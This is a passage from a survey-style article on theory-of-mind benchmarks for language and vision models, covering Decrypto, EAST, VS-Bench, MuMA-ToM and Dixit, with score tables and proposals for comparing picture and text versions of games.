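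But poor prediction can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers told Llama 3 70B which move its partner was about to make, it still had a regret of 0.238 per round, compared with 0.083 for the simple program, which had to learn from experience. VS-Bench couldn't have isolated this problem, because its models predicted the moves of one set of players and mostly played with another.

The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reversed the pattern. It played better than the simple program but predicted only 63.7% of its partner's moves, so it must have found the winning response without being able to state reliably what it was responding to. But its regret rose to 0.906 against a partner whose moves depended on previous rounds. All these models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the figures are useful mainly for showing that a model can predict a partner's moves well but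 respond to them poorly, or the reverse.

Story questions can reveal a related gap. The SimpleToM test, described in *Jev-ToM* (2026), has separate questions about what a character knows, what the character will do and whether an action was reasonable. Models that answer the first question correctly often fail to apply that answer to the other two. All three questions still only require the model to comment on a story.

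### Decrypto

Decrypto is a board game in which a hint has to be clear to one player and obscure to another. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts it for three players, with Alice and Bob as a team and Eve trying to intercept their messages.

Alice and Bob share four secret keywords in a fixed order, for example:

1. star
2. jazz
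3. thunder
4. plane

Each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4, and gives one hint for each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob matches these hints to the keywords jazz, thunder and plane to work out the code. Eve hears the same hints but has never seen the keywords, so on the first turn she can only guess among the 24 possible codes.

After each turn, everyone learns the code. If an earlier hint for digit 3 was "lightning", Eve can guess that "Zeus" also belongs to 3, even though she doesn't know the keyword is "thunder". Alice therefore needs hints that fit the keywords but are hard to connect to her earlier hints. Eve wins if she intercepts two codes or if Bob misreads two. Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns.

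Dixit storytellers face much the same problem as Alice, but she knows in advance who is supposed to understand her and exactly what each listener knows. A vague hint is also riskier for her than a vague clue is in Dixit, because it may keep Bob, as well as Eve, from understanding.

Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which people played Alice and Bob against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. They then replayed the games with different models in Bob's place, keeping the human hints and Eve's guesses.

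| Bob | Misread codes in ten games | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 11 | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 12.7 | 17% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 5.5 |
| Word-similarity program (GloVe) | 20 | 0% | 3.1 |

The results for Bob are averages over three runs, except the human Bob's. Claude 3.7, from early 2025, came fairly close to the human players. The comparison slightly favours people, because each human Alice saw how her own partner had interpreted her earlier hints before she chose later ones.

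The program in the last row, GloVe, chooses hints and guesses by how often words occur in similar contexts. It lost every game with a human Alice, but two copies of it outperformed every pair of language models that Lupu and colleagues tested. The copies share one list of associations, so Bob will correctly place even a distantly related word that Alice gives as a hint. GloVe ranks "oil" as the 50th closest word to "fire", while Word2Vec, a similar program, doesn't rank it among the closest thousand. Mixed teams of the two fail when the hints become that remote.

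A Dixit storyteller is at a disadvantage when the other players are copies that think like it, but in Decrypto, thinking alike can help Alice and Bob understand each other without either considering what the other knows. Lupu and colleagues found no such advantage for language models paired with themselves, but it was large for the word-similarity programs.

### Two experiments from child psychology

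Lupu and colleagues also used Decrypto to recreate two experiments originally done with children. The first is the Smarties task, in which a child opens a sweets box, finds pencils, and is asked what they had thought was inside or what another child would think was inside. In the Decrypto version, Eve first guesses the four keywords. The researchers then reveal the keywords in two separate requests, asking in one what she had thought they were and in the other what a second interceptor would think they were.

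The easy version accepts any answer that differs from the real keywords. Most models did well on it, but a model can pass just by not repeating the words it has been shown. The hard version requires the exact four words Eve originally guessed, and every model scored 10% or less.

A low score on the hard version isn't clear evidence of weak theory of mind. The model can't recall its original guess and has to reconstruct it. A few hints usually fit many sets of four words, and a second interceptor could reasonably guess a different set. Researchers also can't turn off the randomness in some reasoning models' answers, which makes an exact match less likely.

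The second experiment, which is more informative, is based on Piaget's three-mountain problem, in which a child has to say what a scene looks like from somebody else's seat. After Alice has given her hints, the researchers ask her to predict Eve's guess. Eve intercepted about 52% of the codes, but on nearly every turn, every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that she would succeed. They did so even on the first turn, when she has a one-in-24 chance, and even when the prompt stressed that Eve didn't know the keywords.

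This is like the Hanabi error, where a model expected its partner to play a card that the partner couldn't see. Here the models also failed to act on their prediction, because if Alice expected Eve to guess the code, she should have chosen different hints.

Prediction accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. A model that always predicts an interception is right about 52% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B, the only model that allowed for Eve's ignorance, had lower accuracy than the others. Lupu and colleagues emphasise that newer reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 and o1 did worse than this older model. The published summary of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* compares the models' gaps to those of children under five. The paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, when the models tested were already more than a year old.

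The study also included a small Llama model that other researchers had trained on theory-of-mind stories. With human partners, it lasted 2.5 turns on average as Bob, compared with 3.0 for the same model without that training, so the training evidently didn't help it in the game.

### Choosing the same word as a partner

In Decrypto, Alice can send Bob a message. Players who can't communicate have to look for a focal point, or Schelling point, which is an option that each expects the other to choose. Two people who have to meet in a city without arranging a place might both go to the main station, because each expects the other to think of it. An obvious clue in Dixit fails because it also creates a focal point.

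*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a test of this kind called EAST. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words in random order. They win if they pick the same word. The researchers vary only what the copies know about each other.

Suppose player 1 is a tailor, player 2 is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle".

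| What the players know | Expected word | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It is the only word connected with both |
| The tailor knows about the surgeon, but not the reverse | scalpel | The surgeon can't take tailoring into account, so the tailor has to adapt |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | The other words depend on a profession that the partner may not share |

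Each player also knows what the other knows. In the second case, the surgeon is told that the other player knows about surgery, so choosing "scalpel" makes sense for both players.

This design is similar to the test proposed earlier for Dixit, where the picture stays the same and the audience changes. The words are identical in all three conditions, so a player with a fixed preference can succeed in only one of them. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word one time in 16.

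Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models, including only one frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored near 100% in the first two conditions with all three prompts. When neither player knew the other's profession, it struggled unless prompted to think about what the other player knew and would do.

With most of the other models, which ranged from 1 to 31 billion parameters, both players chose the expected word in about 20% to 30% of games in the second condition. Usually the tailor made the mistake, choosing "fabric" or "stitches" as if the surgeon knew about tailoring. In the third condition, the models almost always failed without the extra prompt, and most succeeded in 10% to 30% of games with it. Typically, at least one player picked the word for its own profession.

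Each combination of model, condition and prompt had only ten games. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and three out of ten with anything from 7% to 65%. The ten scenarios also aren't fully independent, since two of them pair a tailor with a surgeon and use almost the same words. The difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small models is large enough to be reliable despite these limits, but most differences among the small models are not.

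Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so as a player it had to find the word it had chosen to connect two professions. Other models may lose points because they make slightly different associations. These differences can't explain Gemini's success in the second condition as easily, because players there have to set aside the connecting word.

The expected word is also debatable when neither player knows the other's profession. Players could choose "bicycle" because it is unrelated to the rest, or "stitches" because it is related to two of the other words. An observant tailor might work out from "scalpel" that the partner is a surgeon. Rocca and colleagues count a match on "stitches" here as accidental, although the players would have won the game. They haven't yet tested people, so nobody knows how often two humans would choose "bicycle".

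Gemini 3.1 Pro also classified the errors in the models' written reasoning. When only the tailor was informed, the most common error was misstating or ignoring what the partner knew, a failure of literal theory of mind. In many other games, the reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly, but the players still chose different words. Rocca and colleagues haven't checked these classifications systematically against human ones.

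### Story questions, word games and picture games

A program can also do well in a game for a reason unrelated to reasoning, such as making fewer invalid moves than its opponents. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses a competition with 944 submitted programs and four games, including Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a teammate to several words on a board and away from the others. Many programs made invalid moves, so the Codenames rankings partly reflected which programs avoided them. In Secret Mafia, a relative of Werewolf, a program could rise in the rankings largely because its opponents made invalid moves.

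Whether a test requires a model to act or only to answer doesn't depend on whether it uses images. A model playing Decrypto or EAST receives only text, but it has to act on its view of the other players, as a Dixit storyteller does. The prediction questions in VS-Bench include pictures but require only an answer. A fair test of what pictures contribute would therefore compare the same game with and without them.

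| | Story questions | Word games | Picture games |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Answers a question about a character in a finished story | Gives hints, interprets them or chooses a word | Gives clues, chooses decoys, votes or moves a character; in VS-Bench, also predicts moves |
| Who determines the right answer | The person who wrote the test | Mainly the other players, whose choices decide whether a hint or word succeeds; EAST also has an expected word | The other players in Dixit; whoever made the recorded move in VS-Bench's prediction questions |
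| Risk of memorised items | High for the classic stories and published variations, lower for newly written ones | Low in Decrypto, where 680 keywords give 8.8 billion sets of four; higher in EAST if models train on its ten published scenarios | Low with new pictures; high with Dixit's 84 original cards and their recorded clues |
| Shortcuts | Recognising the plot, or always naming the place where the character left the object | Matching words by similarity, sharing a partner's associations, or benefiting from opponents' invalid moves | Matching clues with pictures, giving vague clues that succeed by luck, or predicting the best move without considering the player |

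## What pictures add to the test

In a word game such as Decrypto, everyone who knows the keyword "thunder" sees the same word. Players have less common ground with a picture, because each of them has to decide what it shows and which parts matter before working out how anyone else will see it.

### What a picture leaves open

In the DixitArena round with the clue about the hollow hall, the target picture showed a bare room with a mounted deer's head, a cat and a puddle. The storyteller wrote about silence and emptiness. A storyteller who noticed the cat first would have written a different clue, and would also have had to guess whether the listeners noticed the cat. If the players were given a written description instead, such as "a bare room with a mounted deer's head, a cat and a puddle", its writer would already have picked out four things, and every player would read the same four.

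Dixit's cards are surreal, so people disagree about what they mean. A man on floating stairs might suggest ambition to one player and a bad dream to another, and neither is wrong. Players therefore have more to work out about one another than they would with a shared word, which is the best reason to use pictures in a theory of mind test like this.

The drawback is that a model can misread a picture, and the mistake may then look like poor theory of mind. Kimi-VL's clue for the woman in the snow mentioned a head injury. In a real game, listeners looking for an injured woman might all have missed the card. The storyteller would then have scored nothing, just like one who saw the card correctly but chose too obscure a clue. In Xu and colleagues' example from the cooking game Overcooked, a model has to predict the blue chef's next action. The model doesn't notice that the chef is already holding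 a dish of soup, so it predicts that the chef will reach for the pot. VS-Bench counts this as a failure to infer what another player intends.

Misreading can also raise the storyteller's score. Suppose a clue is so plain that all three listeners would find the card if they saw the pictures correctly, but each independently misreads them one time in five and votes for another card. The storyteller then scores in 48% of rounds (3 × 0.8 × 0.2) instead of none, and would score less often if the listeners' vision improved.

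### Replacing the pictures with text

Telling the model what is in the picture is one way to separate seeing from reasoning. Xu and colleagues did this in three of their games: Hanabi, Breakthrough and Monster Hunt. The table averages the published scores of eight reasoning models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Returns are scaled so that a random player gets 0 and a very strong player gets 100.

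| Game | Moves predicted, pictures | Moves predicted, text | Return, pictures | Return, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | 42.1% | 44.1% | 27.8 | 29.3 |
| Breakthrough | 24.4% | 26.8% | 31.3 | 36.9 |
| Monster Hunt | 42.3% | 49.8% | 19.9 | 27.1 |
| All three | 36.3% | 40.2% | 26.3 | 31.1 |

Text helped a little on average. It raised the return in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and game, lowered it in 7 and made no difference in 5. With so few games per model, the returns also vary a lot. In Hanabi, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's return rose from 6.7 to 33.8 with text, while Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro's fell from 56.7 to 37.5.

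The benefit of text in Breakthrough may be larger than the table suggests. The table uses figures from the paper's appendix, but the main results give lower returns with pictures for o3 and for UI-TARS 1.5 (5 instead of 30). Using the main results would raise the average gain from text from 5.6 points to 10.6.

Even so, the models given text were far behind people given pictures, whose average return in these three games was about 80. Misread pictures therefore can't be the only reason for the models' poor results. The models mostly couldn't work out a good move even from an accurate description.

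The clearest gains with text were in Monster Hunt, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's return rose from 21.5 to 50.4 and o3's from 24.0 to 45.3. Gemini also predicted more of the other player's moves (55.0%, up from 35.8%), but o3 predicted fewer (50.8%, down from 57.8%). Its higher return therefore suggests that text helped o3 with some other part of the game, such as keeping track of where things were.

These games are also a limited test of what pictures contribute, because text can describe everything that matters in the pictures. The Hanabi picture is mostly letters and numbers, and a list of pieces and their squares fully describes a Breakthrough board. None of the pictures has a mood, or a detail that one player might notice and another overlook. They mainly add the task of reading the game state before reasoning about it.

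### Taking the picture away

A harsher test is to replace the picture with a blank image. Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) did this with InternVL 8B and MiniCPM 8B in *Belief Without Behavior*. They used MOSAIC, where Marie either guides a partner to a treasure or steers the partner away, and compared the normal view of the room, a blank image, and a version that added the other character's face.

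The table shows the share of trials that ended as predicted, averaged over the four conditions. It seems to leave out trials in which the partner reached neither box, so chance would produce a score of 0.5.

| Model | Normal picture | Blank picture | Picture with the other's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| MiniCPM 8B | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Blanking the picture made little difference to the outcomes. MiniCPM's signals as Marie hardly changed either, so the model probably made little use of the picture.

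InternVL's signals became clearer without the picture. When Marie was supposed to help without considering her partner's beliefs, her movement score rose from 0.04 to 0.56 and her gaze score from 0.12 to 0.54, where 1 means she always pointed to the treasure. Yan and colleagues suggest that the picture had been distracting the model. This is plausible because the text already gave the coordinates of both characters and both boxes, and the model may have found the treasure more easily with only one source to follow. But the clearer signals barely helped the partner, who found the treasure in 54% of these trials, up from 49%.

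For these two models, success in MOSAIC doesn't measure visual social reasoning. In one of the printed examples, the text even gave the partner a number for Marie's emotion. A better test would keep the picture and delete the coordinates, so that a model would have to use the picture to follow Marie.

Yan and colleagues conclude that neither model responded systematically to what was in the picture, but scores were higher for the version with the face than for the normal picture in seven of the eight comparisons. Each score comes from at most 50 trials, so any single difference could be chance. A larger experiment could show whether the models did use information from the face, which is the part of the picture that the coordinates can't replace.

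### Seeing from another side

Visual tests that don't involve a game can include direct questions about something that is only in the picture. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, gave 37 models two sets of questions. One set has 100 pictures, many of ambiguous everyday situations, with questions about what somebody intends. The other has 241 items based on Piaget's three-mountain problem. Three or four cans replace the mountains, a doll faces them from a different angle, and the model has to say what the doll sees.

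Every model did better than chance (25%) on intentions, and GPT-4o came close to human accuracy. On the doll's viewpoint, no model did better than chance (about 29%), and GPT-4o did worse than most of the others. Larger models tended to be better at judging intentions but no better at taking the doll's viewpoint. Models' scores on the two sets were almost uncorrelated (0.03).

Gao and colleagues argue that the models saw the cans properly but answered from their own point of view, as children of about four do. Their evidence is that all the models scored significantly below chance. A model that couldn't make out the picture should score near chance, whereas one that keeps choosing the camera's view should score below it. The trend line for the viewpoint scores is at about 14%, half of what guessing would produce.

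This is a good argument against general blindness, but a model might still recognise the cans and fail to tell which way the doll faces. If it then chose the answer that looks most like the picture it was given, it would make the same errors as a model that understood the doll's position and ignored it. Asking each model which way the doll is facing would help tell the two apart.

The comparison with people also needs care. The human scores come from 22 college students, and the researchers rewrote any question that fewer than 80% of them answered correctly, so people were bound to do well.

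The high scores on intentions don't necessarily require reasoning about a mind either. If a picture shows someone reaching for a door handle, a model can answer correctly by knowing that people who reach for door handles usually open doors. Gao and colleagues suggest that models may infer intentions from such general knowledge, without simulating another person's view.

A poor sense of physical viewpoint could explain some of the left-right errors in MOSAIC, where the characters face each other. It matters less in Dixit, since all the players see the same cards from the front and differ in what the pictures remind them of.

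### Finding a missing ball

In a photograph of a football match, most of the players are probably looking at the ball. In *Spot the Ball*, Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this to build a test in which the social information is in people's bodies and eyes. They took 150 frames from football, basketball and volleyball broadcasts, erased the ball and filled in the gap with an image generator. They laid a grid of 60 squares over each picture and asked where the ball had been.

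The ball covered just over two squares on average, so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time. The 150 participants were right 20% to 34% of the time, depending on the sport. None of the four models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B) scored above 17% in any sport. The models' wrong answers were also further off. In volleyball, people missed by 72 pixels on average and the models by 143 to 173 with the basic prompt.

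Models chose squares near a player about 90% of the time, compared with 65% to 75% for people, although the ball was near a player in only 52% of the pictures. This tendency hurts their performance most in volleyball, where the ball is in the air much of the time.

Balamurugan and colleagues also say that the models tended to guess near the centre of the picture. This can't explain why people did better, because people favoured the centre even more by the researchers' own overall measure.

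The researchers distinguish three steps at which a model could fail: knowing which cues matter, reading those cues from the picture, and combining them into a location. Two further prompts help narrow this down. The first told the models to pay attention to the players' posture and gaze. This helped only sometimes and never brought the models up to human performance, so the main problem is probably not that they don't know which cues matter.

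The second prompt asked the model separate questions about the players' positions, posture and gaze, then gave it its own answers before it guessed. The models mentioned gaze more often in their explanations, but their guesses didn't consistently improve. In volleyball, the average error of Llama and Qwen rose to more than 270 pixels. They could have misread where people were looking and relied on that mistake, or read it correctly but failed to turn it into a location.

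The models may have misread the pictures. They did worst in volleyball, where each player takes up about 6,600 pixels, a third of the area a player takes up in basketball. Other tests have also found that models are poor at judging gaze. To check, researchers could tell the models in text the true direction of each player's gaze. If the models then found the ball, their earlier mistakes would have come from poor vision.

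Success wouldn't prove theory of mind either, because someone who knows volleyball can guess a lot from a player in mid-jump without considering what anybody sees or wants. All four models were also fairly small or inexpensive, so the results don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

### Beliefs and goals in videos

In *MuMA-ToM*, Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating vision from reasoning by giving one model the correct facts about the scene. They generated 225 scenes of two people in a simulated home and wrote 900 multiple-choice questions about them. Each scene is part video and part text, and answering the questions requires both.

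In one example, John asks Mary where the beer is, and she says it is on the coffee table. In the video, he finds it there. The question is where Mary was least likely to believe the beer was, if she was trying to hinder John. The answer is the coffee table, because she must have meant to send him to the wrong place and been mistaken about where the beer was. Other questions are about whether someone is helping or hindering, or what one person thinks the other wants.

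Eighteen people answered a sample of 90 questions. With three options each, guessing would be right a third of the time.

| | All questions | Helping or hindering | Beliefs | Beliefs about the other's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5% | 94.4% | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| LIMP | 76.6% | 67.7% | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.4% | 43.9% | 78.9% | 46.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 52.8% | 37.2% | 93.6% | 27.5% |
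| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 39.6% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

The researchers built their own system, LIMP, from two of the same models. Gemini 1.5 Pro lists what happens in the video, and GPT-4o combines this list with the text and fills in the gaps. If John "grabs some object" in the list just after asking for juice, GPT-4o infers that the object is juice. This step raised the accuracy of the recorded actions from 54.4% to 86.6%.

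LIMP then works backwards from behaviour to a state of mind. Each possible answer becomes a hypothesis *H* about what the person believes and wants. GPT-4o estimates how likely each of the person's actions and remarks would be if *H* were true, and LIMP multiplies the results:

P(*H* | behaviour) ∝ P(*H*) × Π P(actionₜ | past, *H*) × P(remarkₜ | past, *H*)

Suppose Sarah has just put a potato in the fridge and, when asked, says it is there. If she were trying to hinder the other person, she would be very unlikely to say this, so the hypothesis that she is hindering gets a low probability. The pragmatic listener in the rational speech act model reasons the same way.

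GPT-4o scored 50.6% by watching and only 53.2% when Shi and colleagues gave it the true list of actions, so its main problem here was using the information. LIMP scored 76.6% with its backwards reasoning and 55.3% without it.

Vision still mattered, because LIMP also needed a fairly accurate account of the video. Its remaining errors include Gemini reporting actions that never happened. If a model is bad at both vision and reasoning, improving only one may not raise its score.

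The same could be true of VS-Bench, where a small average gain from text doesn't prove that the models perceived the images well enough. In Monster Hunt, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest returns with text, gained 21 and 29 points from it, while the other six models gained about 1 point on average. Poor vision may hold back strong reasoners most, because they can use the information in the text.

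All the models in the *MuMA-ToM* table date from 2024. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) gives results for a somewhat newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on EgoToM, a test with first-person videos and three kinds of question. The model was right 86% of the time on the easiest kind, close to people's 88%. On the other two kinds, it scored 47% and 40%, while people scored 72% and 78%.

Those results also include a case where pictures seem to help. GPT-4 scored 70%, 42% and 41% from text, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 85%, 51% and 47% from video frames. The models are different, so the video may not fully explain the higher scores. But a written description of a real scene always leaves things out, while a description of a game board can be complete, and Dixit cards are more like real scenes in this respect.

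### The same Dixit rounds in pictures and in words

Having the same models play the same rounds of Dixit twice with identical hands, once with pictures and once with written descriptions, would directly measure what the pictures contribute. Each storyteller would also predict the listeners' votes.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Clues are equally obvious in both versions | Habit or poor judgement of the listeners, not misread pictures |
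| Clues work better with descriptions | The storyteller had misread the pictures or how well its clues fitted them |
| Clues work worse with descriptions | The pictures gave the storyteller ideas that the descriptions left out |
| Only the listeners' accuracy changes | The pictures affect voting more than clue-giving |

If every player reads the same description of a card, they will all have the same details in mind and may vote alike, which makes partial success harder. Instead, several people could describe each card independently, and each player could get a different person's description. The players would then know roughly what the others had in front of them but not which details stood out, much as they do with pictures.

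A second problem is that descriptions make matching easier. If a description contains the word "snow", a listener can connect it with a clue about winter without picturing anything. A simple program that votes for the description most similar to the clue would show how many votes such matching could explain.

The results might also depend on which player has the pictures. A fuller version of the test would give the storyteller pictures and the listeners descriptions, then swap them. If clues became less obvious only when the storyteller had descriptions, the cause would have to be in how the storyteller handles them.

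The existing tournaments are too small for such a comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in partial success from 25% to 35%, each version would need about 330 rounds per storyteller, or somewhat fewer if the analysis compares matching rounds. The largest tournament so far, by Ahuja and colleagues, had about 210.

For the strongest models in those tournaments, descriptions would probably not change the clues much. A storyteller that misreads its card should often write a clue that nobody can solve. GPT-5 almost never did, so it evidently saw its cards well enough to describe them. Misreading is a more likely problem for the smaller models in DixitArena, where far more clues led nobody to the target.

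Before running a tournament, researchers could replace the pictures in DixitBench with descriptions to measure how much of a listener's error comes from vision. To test storytellers, they could give the models in Kommers and colleagues' study a written description of each target and have coders rate the new clues on the same scales. If a model that reads about a woman in a long blue cloak still gives the clue "A woman in a long blue cloak", poor vision does not explain why the clue is so literal.
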